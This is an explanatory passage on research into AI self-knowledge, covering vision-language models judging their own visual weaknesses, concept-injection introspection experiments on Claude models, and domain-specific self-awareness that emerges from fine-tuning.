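*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested a harder kind of transfer in models that read images. The researchers trained three models on their own accuracy at some types of visual task, then tested whether they could tell which of two other types they were better at. The models were right for 39 to 63% of these pairs, about what guessing would give. Choosing the type with the higher average accuracy among other models gave the right answer for at least 94% of pairs. None of the three models learned reliably more from its own accuracy than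 from another model's.

### Evidence from inside models

If one mechanism served every kind of self-knowledge, disturbing it should affect them all. Lindsey compared several introspective behaviours in Anthropic's Claude models by injecting concepts at different layers. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named an injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, with no false alarms in 100 trials. In a test closer to self-recognition, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model tended to answer no, unless Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its activity just before the word appeared.

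In Opus 4 and 4.1, two of the behaviours, including detection of injected concepts, were most sensitive to injections about two-thirds of the way through the model. Disowning an inserted word was most sensitive to injections at an earlier layer. Lindsey infers that the first two behaviours may share a mechanism and that the third probably uses a different one. The layers are only indirect evidence of which behaviours share a mechanism, because two mechanisms can occupy the same layer and one mechanism can extend over several.

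Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, generally did best across the experiments, as a general factor would predict. But they are successive versions of one model, so they count as little more than one observation. Among the other models, detection of injected concepts did not correlate strongly with capability. Some older models did better in versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests, so part of the difference between models may come from how readily they refuse.

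The two findings are compatible, because separate mechanisms can improve together if the same changes in training strengthen them all.

Fine-tuning can also produce self-knowledge that is limited to one subject. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that when models learned to describe a newly trained behaviour, the ability was a simple direction in their internal activity, specific to the training domain. The researchers suggest that models may adopt separate self-aware personas for different contexts instead of developing one unified awareness.

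More training might change this. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tests whether a model uses the same internal computation to make a decision and to report on it. During training, faithful reports lagged far behind good decisions and then emerged suddenly, with some transfer between tasks. If other kinds of self-knowledge develop the same way, a short fine-tuning run could end before any transfer appears.
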